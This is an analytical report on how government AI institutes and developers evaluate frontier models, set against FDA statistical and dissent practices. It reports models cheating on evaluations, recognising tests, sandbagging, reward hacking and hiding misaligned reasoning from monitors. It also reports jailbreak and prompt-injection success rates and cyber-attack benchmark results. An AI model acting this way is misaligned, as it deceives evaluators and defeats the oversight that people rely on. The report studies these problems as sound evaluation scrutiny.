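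The other reports from that period all covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. There are probably two reasons for this. President Trump's AI Action Plan, issued in July 2025, directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI also needs no agreement with a developer to test a model it can download, so it has no confidential access to protect.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's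 task.

These differences are large, but the announcement opens with a political statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who says that "American AI dominates" and calls relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His department runs CAISI and also promotes American business. This does not make the scores wrong, but readers should separate the test results from the secretary's conclusions and ask whether CAISI would publish an equally blunt report on an American company.

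In December 2025, CAISI wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, "still lags behind leading U.S. models". The report also gives scores on eight tests. Kimi beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on three of them, including a mathematics test on which it also beat OpenAI's GPT-5, by 93.1% to 91.8%. It was well behind both models on hacking and software engineering. The headline is a fair summary, but the individual scores are more useful to a buyer who mainly needs mathematics.

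CAISI then evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its later reports cover Kimi K3 and two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Each of these reports came out after the model's launch, so it could not have informed the developer's decision to release the model.

### Did CAISI stop publishing in June 2026?

The Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models, according to a June 9 Wall Street Journal story relayed in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). The order reportedly came from officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

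The administration has not published the order or a justification for it. The Journal's headline linked the move to growing national-security concerns, which is plausible because a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers. Rivalry within the government may also have played a part. The Journal's report came a week after the June executive order on AI testing, which some officials thought gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

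Two members of Congress asked for an explanation. On June 30, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the reported halt. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) praised CAISI's public work on the abilities and security weaknesses of Chinese models. In August, Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick with a narrower complaint, that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

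CAISI still released a summary of its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 and a joint paper with UK AISI on Kimi K3 on July 23. NIST also lists draft guidance on measuring the extra ability that AI gives people, open for comment until February 2027, and an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but this is wrong as a general statement.

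These accounts are easiest to reconcile if the halt applied only to reports on American models. All the model reports that followed were about Chinese models, and the Action Plan tells CAISI to publish such reports. A halt limited to American models would not have ended a regular series, because CAISI had not published a report devoted to one since o1. The order may have stopped reports that were about to appear, or it may only have made an existing practice a rule. Outsiders cannot tell which without the text of the order.

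The reports on Chinese models changed too. The Kimi K2 paper had a section on censorship, which found the model highly censored in Chinese but much less so in English. The Kimi K3 paper covers only hacking. This fits Khanna's complaint. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) cite press reports about CAISI's latest evaluations to support that complaint.

### The Kimi K3 paper

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of a current government report. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. The institutes published on July 23, so defenders had a few days' warning before anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards.

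In ExploitBench, one of the testers' two main exercises, the model gets 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, and tries to turn each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker wants on the target. The leading models managed this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other exercise, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of 10 attempts. The institutes conclude from this that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They also note that the simulation has no active defenders, sets no penalty for triggering alarms and contains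 a deliberate route to the target.

For this comparison, the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers normally get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. So although the American models are more capable, an ordinary criminal may find Kimi K3 easier to misuse.

The text does not name the American models, describing them only as "the most cyber-capable." Seven months earlier, CAISI's Kimi K2 report named GPT-5 and Opus 4 and gave their scores. The change would be consistent with a ban on publishing the abilities of leading American models, though the institutes give no reason for it.

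### Who runs CAISI

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives the same figure and puts NIST's total funding for AI research and measurement at $55 million. Sexton estimated CAISI's funding at $15 million.

It has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job in April 2026 after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, although he had given up his shares in the company. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

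The White House has gained more control over the centre. Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it in about April, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to the two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

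Critics told the AP that politics could influence the centre's decisions and that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but the critics have the better case for someone deciding how far to trust a CAISI report. Cairncross is reportedly one of the officials who ordered the halt in publication, and he would now supervise people who produce the findings. CAISI testers have no protection like the FDA's ban on changing a finished review.

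### What voluntary access means for independence

CAISI has voluntary agreements with five American developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match the priorities of the AI Action Plan. That month, CAISI still had no permanent legal basis, although some lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for this testing in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

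An institute that tests by invitation depends on the developer for more than the model itself. In 2024 UK AISI listed what it needs for a high-quality evaluation:

- a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, as well as the version that customers will get;
- the ability to turn other safeguards on and off;
- the ability to train the model further;
- regular conversations with the developer's technical staff, including about the results of the company's own tests;
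- enough time to finish, check the results and report back before release.

A developer can meet only some of the testers' requests for access, and the test results will then be weaker. A government report that does not describe the testers' access is therefore hard to interpret, even if nobody doubts the testers' honesty.

Because access is voluntary, an institute may also be reluctant to embarrass a company whose next model it wants to test. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason, and the Sonnet report plainly described how easily the safeguards failed. Any softening would probably be in what the institutes leave unpublished, which outsiders cannot examine. Testers do not need the developer's cooperation to get a downloadable Chinese model, though the government may still want a particular result.

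Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In September 2025, more than a year after Labour won, UK AISI still described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A law requiring developers to provide access would remove much of the pressure to stay on good terms with them. It would not guarantee independence from ministers, because UK AISI, like CAISI, is part of a government department.

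### How to tell a full report from a summary

Both institutes often publish their findings first as a web page that looks complete. NIST's page on Claude 3.5 Sonnet has methods, findings and a conclusion, but the technical report it links to has more than 40 pages. CAISI (2026) posted the key findings on GLM-5.2 on a separate web page, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages. The first step is therefore to look for a link to a longer document and use it.

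The full report on Sonnet contains details that the summary leaves out. The summary says the model was well below human experts on biology questions "in most instances". The full report names the exception, which was reading data tables. The summary warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error, while the full report shows error bars and explains how the institutes calculated them. Only the full report includes the disclaimer about release and the warning that the testers tuned their software for Claude.

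Sometimes there is no longer document, and the reader has to decide whether the web page is enough. A full report should give:

- the exact version of the model, ideally with the identifier that customers use;
- the number of tasks in each test, where they came from and how many attempts the model had;
- the tools and computing power the model could use, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the names and versions of the comparison models;
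- the subjects the testers did not cover, or covered but are not publishing.

The identifier is useful even in a careful report. The Sonnet report gives the model's release date as October 10 in one place and October 22 in another, but it also includes the name "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022", which shows that the second date is correct.

By this standard the Kimi K3 page is more than a summary. It gives the number of tasks and attempts, the computing limits and the state of the safeguards, but it does not name the American models in the text and refers readers to earlier reports for part of its method. The Kimi K2 page also relies on an earlier report, the one on DeepSeek. CAISI had since enlarged its set of censorship questions, and it warns on the page that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Readers who follow such a reference should check for similar changes before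 comparing numbers from the two reports.

NIST marks its pages with the dates of release and latest update, but the pages on Sonnet, DeepSeek and both Kimi models do not explain what changed. NIST updated the Kimi K3 page on August 12, for example, after the weights were due to become public. Anthropic's system cards, by contrast, come with change logs. Anyone who plans to quote a NIST page should save a copy.

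## Checking the statistics

A test score is an estimate, and it helps to know how far off it could be. For a drug trial, an FDA statistician works this out from the data. Readers of an AI report have only the figures the testers published, but they can ask most of the same questions and do some of the arithmetic themselves.

### What an FDA statistician does

FDA statisticians begin work before a trial has results. According to the agency's web page *Office of Biostatistics*, they review proposed studies to check whether the sponsor has fixed a suitable analysis in advance and how it will handle missing data. A trial produces hundreds of numbers, and a company that could pick its main measure after seeing them would nearly always find one that favoured its drug. The FDA's manual for reviewers has separate sections on whether the analysis plan is adequate, on changes to it, and on the risks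 of stopping a trial early.

A sponsor's application gives the FDA data on each patient and programs that produced the sponsor's results. FDA analysts check the data and try to reproduce the sponsor's figures. FDA's *Experiences of CDER Statistical Analysts with NDA/BLA reviews* (2023), a presentation with tips for sponsors, has five slides on those programs. If a medical reviewer's own analysis gives a different answer from the sponsor's, the reviewer may also ask the statistician to redo the analysis, according to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*.

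The statistician then writes a review to a standard outline, FDA's *Biostatistics New Drug Application Review Template* (2005). It calls for reviewers to record the data sets used, judge their quality, and describe the sponsor's methods and any alternatives they tried themselves. Reviewers must explain any conclusion that differs from the sponsor's. The template lists typical problems, such as a main measure that changed during the trial, unplanned looks at the data, and a high dropout rate.

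Patients who feel worse may be more likely to drop out of a trial. If more of them leave the drug group than the placebo group, an analysis of only the remaining patients makes the drug look better than it is. A statistician can fill in the missing scores under several assumptions, including pessimistic ones, and check whether the drug still shows a benefit.

Multiple comparisons are another problem on the list. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing a single test at the usual standard, but a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. With two tests the chance is 9.75%, the error rate that Massie calculated for aducanumab.

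The statistician signs the review. The cover page of the FDA's review of a Merck application due for a decision in June 2021 names the reviewer, Jing Han, and two senior statisticians who concurred. In its 2005 template, the FDA told statisticians to judge the evidence without recommending for or against approval, though Massie did oppose approving aducanumab. The FDA revised the template in 2012, mostly to reorganise it (Gaffney, 2012, *Revised FDA Manual Provides Statistical Reviewers with Standardized Template*).

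### Six questions for an AI report

- **Did the testers fix the tests and the analysis before they saw the results?** If not, they may have kept the tests that gave the answer they expected.
- **How many different tasks were there, and how many attempts did the model get at each?** A percentage alone cannot answer this.
- **What range of true success rates fits the score?** Check what the error bars mean. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK institute, uses standard error bars, which are about half as long as bars for a 95% interval.
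- **Which version of the model did they test?** Developers keep training a model after the first tests.
- **How hard did they try to draw out the model's abilities?** Testers call this elicitation. It includes the tools, the instructions and the computing power they gave the model, and whether they removed its safeguards.
- **Has anyone outside the organisation rerun the analysis from the raw transcripts?** This is the closest equivalent to an FDA statistician reanalysing patient data.

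### How much a few attempts can show

Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task 40 times out of 40. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 7.2%, so the upper limit on the model's success rate, by the usual 95% standard, is about 7%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation, 7.5% here. At a success rate of 7.2%, an attacker who tried another 40 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 300 straight failures to bring the upper limit below 1%.

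In the Kimi K3 paper, UK AISI and CAISI recorded no full takeover of the target in 41 tasks. If those tasks are typical, the model's true success rate could be as high as 7%. The leading models averaged 20 out of 41, far above that, so Kimi K3 was clearly well behind them. The result is much weaker evidence that Kimi K3 can't fully take over a target at all.

Suppose a model succeeds three times in ten. The score is 30%, but an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the model could be one that rarely succeeds or one that usually does. A model with a true success rate of 7% would get three or more successes in ten attempts only about one time in 40, and a model with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer about as rarely.

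Both sums assume that the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts at one task tend to turn out alike, because a given task is easy or hard for a given model. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, where 0 means that attempts at the same task are unrelated and 1 means that they all end the same way. Take ten attempts at each of ten tasks, with a correlation of 0.5:

100 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 100 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 18

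The 100 attempts give about as much information as 18 independent ones. If the model succeeded half the time, the margin of error would be about 23 percentage points either way instead of 10. Adding new tasks would help much more than repeating the same ten, since even 1,000 attempts at each would be equivalent to only about 20 independent attempts. The correction matters more when a report makes a claim about a whole type of task, such as "expert-level hacking", than when the claim is only about those ten tasks.

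### Better statistical models

*HiBayES*, a 2025 UK AISI post introducing a statistical method, raises the same problem. It explains that test data is nested, with attempts grouped by task and tasks grouped by subject. Analysts often average the attempts and then run a simple comparison, which can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Small samples make this worse, and they are hard to avoid when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. The method estimates all the levels together, so it can show how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

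In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray make a similar complaint about tests of whether models resist attacks. Analysts commonly assume that the prompts are independent, but many are variations on one idea. When they grouped similar prompts, Llewellyn and Gray improved their estimates by 4% to 73%, depending on the case.

In 2025, UK AISI also published a method for checking the AI systems that often grade test answers. A grader that scores answers too high adds an error unrelated to the model under test.

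AISI's later paper *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that ends a run once the estimate reaches a precision the testers set in advance, or once more data no longer changes the range. In trials on public tests, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts without affecting the scores. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for. It also records why it stopped each time. The FDA similarly expects a drug trial that ends early to follow a rule that the sponsor wrote down beforehand and a reviewer can check.

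### Errors that more attempts won't fix

These margins of error only cover chance. If a test is wrong in one direction, repeating it will give a more precise wrong answer.

Too little computing power is one cause. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a model that reaches the cap counts as having failed. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK institute AISI raised the cap on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, rose from about two hours to 14. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks.

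Newer models gained more from the extra computing power than older ones, so a low cap can also hide progress. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. The 4.7-month estimate used the lower cap. With the higher cap, the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper. The institute now recommends publishing a curve of scores at different budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Extra computing power doesn't always help, however. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

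Transcripts can reveal other faults. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025) describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and problems with tools. Testers may record a refusal as a failure even though the model could have done the task.

Cheating can raise a model's score. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task or probed the test software for the answer. Every model the institute checked tried something of this kind. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. UK AISI treats its counts as minimums because the AI monitor it used to find these attempts can miss some.

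A model's attempt to cheat only spoils its score if the attempt works and nobody notices. UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation they publish, and they believe that no successful cheating affected the published results. They can't rely on asking the models, which described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked. A report that gives a high score without describing any search for cheating deserves less trust.

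### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test makes it look safer than it is.

Drug trials have a related problem when patients or doctors find out who is getting the drug. Researchers usually hide this from them, because people who know may report symptoms differently. The FDA template lists this problem as "breaking the blind." Enrolling more patients doesn't solve it, because the new patients can find out too.

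Larger samples don't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Testers would see violations in 10% × 5% = 0.5% of runs. With 1,000 runs, they would expect about five violations. With 100,000, they would expect about 500 and could report a narrow 95% confidence interval of 0.46% to 0.54%, but the rate in real tasks would be ten times higher.

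Testers could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised the test and how it behaved when it didn't, but both are hard to find out. UK AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of the human operators and part of the institute's research history.

Developers can count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is the model's reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI sensibly advises reading the absence of failures in its alignment tests alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. But a count of these mentions misses anything the model doesn't write down. UK AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and they could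 also recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model could also do badly on purpose when it recognises a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI wrote in its 2025 trends report that models could sometimes do this when told to, but that there was not yet evidence of them doing it spontaneously. Readers should look for tests built to resemble real use and for a comparison of the model's behaviour when it does and doesn't seem to suspect a test, because a larger sample can't replace either.

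### UK AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack later used on Kimi K3, in three of ten attempts. It was the first model to do so. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

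UK AISI states the number of attempts and the computing budget for every model in its charts. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens, so comparing those two is fair. Some older models had fewer attempts at the full budget, and two never got more than 10 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit, and the institute expects it would do better with more tokens.

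The uncertainty is harder to judge. The shaded bands on the chart show the best and worst attempts, not a confidence interval. A confidence interval usually narrows as testers add attempts, but the gap between best and worst can only stay the same or grow. For the smaller hacking challenges, UK AISI reports in its post a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, with five runs per task, but doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't work out a margin of error.

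All ten attempts were on one simulated network, so they provide little evidence about other networks. UK AISI's main conclusion is that the model is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it has access, which requires little more than one genuine success in those conditions. The institute doesn't claim that the model could beat active defenders, which the simulation lacks. It is also careful about the model's failure on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with the industrial ones.

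In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The success rate on "The Last Ones" was twice the earlier version's, but if both versions really succeeded 45% of the time, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The first success on "Cooling Tower" is a better reason to think the model had improved.

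UK AISI doesn't publish an analysis plan with its Mythos post or mention any outside reanalysis. US AISI and UK AISI's 2024 report on o1 was more formal, with separate sections on the number of attempts, uncertainty, model settings and transcript review. The Mythos post gives much of the equivalent information in captions.

### CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It reached that figure with a version of item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. The chance of success depends only on the gap between the two:

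chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Because the method estimates difficulty separately, it can compare models that did not all attempt the same tasks. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 1232 to 1288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 972 to 1026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 772 to 828 |
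| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 703 to 795 |

On a task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance. The intervals for DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini overlap, and CAISI reasonably calls those two similar.

The single score hides large differences between tests. DeepSeek did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the science tests. It did much worse on hacking (32% against 46%) and on the programming test PortBench (44% against 60%). Someone who needs a model for mathematics would learn little from the eight-month gap.

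CAISI did well on advance planning. It states that it committed to its tests beforehand and did not choose them by their results. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, the model looked only about two months behind, compared with eight on CAISI's tests. That six-month difference comes from the choice of tests, and the intervals in the table may not reflect it. CAISI also gives no margin of error for its eight-month estimate. One of its charts shows tests on which DeepSeek lags, so the overall score is better evidence than that chart.

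An FDA statistician would probably ask about the missing data. CAISI ran only some of the hacking tasks on DeepSeek and used the statistical model to estimate its score on the full set at 32%. Hacking counts for a fifth of the overall result, but CAISI doesn't show how much that result would change under other assumptions. It also doesn't say how many times each model attempted each task.

CAISI limited the models to 1 million tokens per task on the hacking test and PortBench. It weights its tokens, so the figure isn't directly comparable with UK AISI's 50 million, but the limit seems low. Giving all the models the same limit makes the comparison fairer, but the results could still understate the gap between them if the stronger models would have gained more from a higher limit.

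Anyone with enough hardware can check part of this work by downloading DeepSeek V4 Pro and running the public tests. CAISI did a small check like this when it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to make sure it had set the model up correctly. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench while CAISI keeps it private. Keeping it private helps keep the answers out of models' training data, but readers have to trust CAISI's scoring of that test.

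### Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's card for the same model that UK AISI tested combines several kinds of evidence to judge whether the model could do AI research on its own: scores on set tasks, a survey of staff, examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's own researchers, a trend in general ability, and outside testing. Neither government report has such a broad range of evidence. But an FDA statistician would want to know, before any results came in, how Anthropic planned to weigh a good test score against an unimpressed researcher, because without a rule, two careful people could disagree about the same evidence.

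The card has a note on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. It also has a section updating the scores of previous models. Readers comparing models should use the updated scores, because those in an older card may no longer be comparable.

Small samples are a problem in system cards too. In the biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion is roughly 54% to 96%. The result also records participants' opinions, and Anthropic would have needed a comparison group working without the model to measure how much it helped.

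Outside testers usually add experiments of their own. METR, for example, gave Opus 5.5 five tasks. Such experiments are useful, but they differ from rescoring the developer's transcripts to check the published figure. A heading such as "External testing" is not enough to infer that someone did this check without an explicit statement.

### Verdicts on statistical review

| Document | Verdict | Main reason |
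|---|---|---|
| FDA statistical review | Present | A named statistician reanalyses the sponsor's data and compares the result with the plan |
| CAISI report on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Partial, close to present | Independent, with intervals and tests chosen in advance, but no number of attempts or margins for individual tests |
| UK AISI report on Mythos Preview | Partial | Independent, with attempts and budgets stated, but no analysis plan, confidence intervals or number of expert tasks |
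| System card | Partial | The developer analyses most of its own results |
| Risk report | Partial | The developer weighs the evidence itself, and a rating such as "low" has no margin of error |
| SB 53 transparency report, legal minimum | Absent | The law requires only summaries and does not mention sample sizes or uncertainty |
| Public summary of an EU Model Report, minimum under the code | Absent | The public gets high-level results, while the AI Office gets the methods and random samples |

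The government institutes could improve their verdicts with fairly little effort. UK AISI said in 2024 that it planned to draft its reports before receiving a model, and it could publish those drafts with their dates. CAISI has promised a fuller account of its scoring method and a detailed description of PortBench. To improve theirs, developers would have to let someone outside the company reanalyse their transcripts and publish the result, which would take more time and mean giving up some control.

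## Looking for recorded disagreement

FDA reviewers disagree fairly often, and not only about drugs as contentious as aducanumab. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined the approval packages for all 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. It found at least one disagreement in 42 packages (24%). In 12 packages (7%), reviewers or managers disagreed about whether to approve the drug.

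AI reports contain much less recorded disagreement than FDA review documents. The best examples come from Anthropic, which has published or permitted detailed objections to its risk reports. But no AI developer or government institute appears to have published a signed objection from someone who helped decide whether to release a model.

### What the FDA count covers

MacGregor and colleagues counted a disagreement when reviewers or managers took different positions on whether to approve the drug, which patients it was for, or the conditions of approval. Ten packages had a disagreement about patients, and 35 had one about conditions, such as safety warnings, follow-up studies or the wording of the label. Some packages had more than one kind of disagreement.

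The researchers read the four documents most likely to describe a dispute: the summary review, the office director's memo, the cross-discipline review and the medical review. They then searched the rest of each package for keywords. One researcher extracted the data and took uncertain cases to the others.

Most of the disagreements were between disciplines or with managers, not between specialists in the same field. In disputes about approval, the medical reviewers opposed it in five cases, the cross-discipline team leader in four and the statisticians in three. The FDA approved 11 of the 12 disputed drugs on condition that the company ran further studies or a programme to manage the risks. The objections may have led to those conditions, but the FDA also sets such conditions for drugs that nobody opposed.

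MacGregor and colleagues could count only recorded disagreements, so the true number is probably higher. Their method could also miss a dispute described in unexpected words outside the four main documents. They looked only at approved drugs because the FDA didn't publish packages for those it refused. All the packages date from before the integrated review, and the researchers questioned whether the FDA would keep publishing disagreements in the new format.

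Three-quarters of the FDA packages had no recorded disagreement, so a single system card without any is weak evidence that AI developers record disagreement less often than the FDA does. A long run of such reports would be stronger evidence. If AI developers recorded disagreements in 24% of their reports, the chance of finding none in ten reports would be 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. For 20 reports it would be about 0.4%. Disagreements about the release itself would be rarer. At the FDA's rate of 7%, it would take about 42 reports for the chance of finding none to fall to 5%.

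These sums assume that the reports are independent, which is doubtful when the same team writes a new card every few weeks. They also assume that AI companies' staff disagree about as often as FDA reviewers do, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.

### How the FDA handles a dispute

The FDA's record-keeping rules make it hard to leave a serious objection out of the file. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 10.70, the file on a significant decision must contain the recommendations of the individual employees who handled it, along with any significant differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Any employee working on the matter may add a memo with their own views. MacGregor and colleagues found that a reviewer had filed an unrequested review of Entresto, a heart-failure drug, and that the regular reviewers disagreed with its conclusions.

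An FDA employee who wants to overturn a decision can appeal under a procedure the agency adopted in 2009. Staff first try to settle the dispute with their supervisors, then use the formal process in their own part of the agency. If that fails, they can go to an agency-wide board. The board mainly considers whether managers followed the proper process and took the relevant evidence into account, and then advises the commissioner.

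Ellis Unger, an office director, used this route in 2016. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, had decided to approve eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, over his objections. The commissioner, Robert Califf, let her decision stand. The FDA published the papers from the appeal when it approved the drug, so anyone can read Unger's case against approval and Califf's reasons for deferring to Woodcock.

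Unger lost, as Massie did over aducanumab. Under the procedure, dissenters can't veto a decision, but someone senior has to answer them in writing.

### Anthropic's pilot report and its two reviews

The closest an AI company has come to publishing this kind of disagreement is still Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report of October 2025. Bowman and colleagues signed the report and published it with two critiques. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote one for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. METR wrote the other. Both groups of reviewers had seen evidence that was not public.

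In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman said that the internal team checked the facts, independently analyzed many of the results and wrote what was "basically" a critique. The team and METR both disagreed with some of the report's framing but accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low.

The most unusual part is the response from Bowman and colleagues, who wrote that they largely agreed with the reviews but did "not endorse every concern" in them. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for a consensus. They listed possible improvements in an appendix. Readers can see what the reviewers thought and that Bowman and colleagues were not fully persuaded, but they cannot see a reply to every point.

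METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records a clear dispute about evidence. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4, the main model in the report, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but pointed out that the argument didn't cover simple reasoning. During training, the model might have learned to recognise a test, or to avoid mentioning a bad goal, without writing anything down. Anthropic's tests might not have shown this kind of reasoning, which METR called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. METR still considered it unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, and the possibility lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion only slightly.

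METR's questions also led Anthropic to find a mistake. The model's written reasoning is useful to monitors only if training hasn't taught the model to make that reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model to do this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount of pressure "may not have been negligible", and revised parts of the report.

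An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime. METR gives these totals in a footnote. The fixes are a good result, but someone who read only the published issues would underestimate how much the reviewers had originally objected to.

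METR tried to find out whether Anthropic's staff had doubts too. It asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that no one had seen the model deliberately underperform in training, and then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one. That person's account didn't differ substantially from Anthropic's, but a single interview is weak evidence about the rest of the staff.

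### How METR grades a claim

METR refined its method for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, which covers Claude Opus 4.6. It breaks Anthropic's case into separate claims and judges each of them in three ways:

- **Analytical rigour:** does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic as confident as it should be?
- **Adequacy of information:** does Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or does it leave gaps that it could easily fill?
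- **Agreement:** does METR believe the claim, given everything it knows?

METR grades rigour and information as "sufficient", "significant issue(s)" or "critical issue(s)". It also labels each objection as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue makes a claim meaningfully less certain without changing the main conclusion, and a critical issue would probably affect that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in the Opus 4.6 report.

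Here are four of the graded claims:

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
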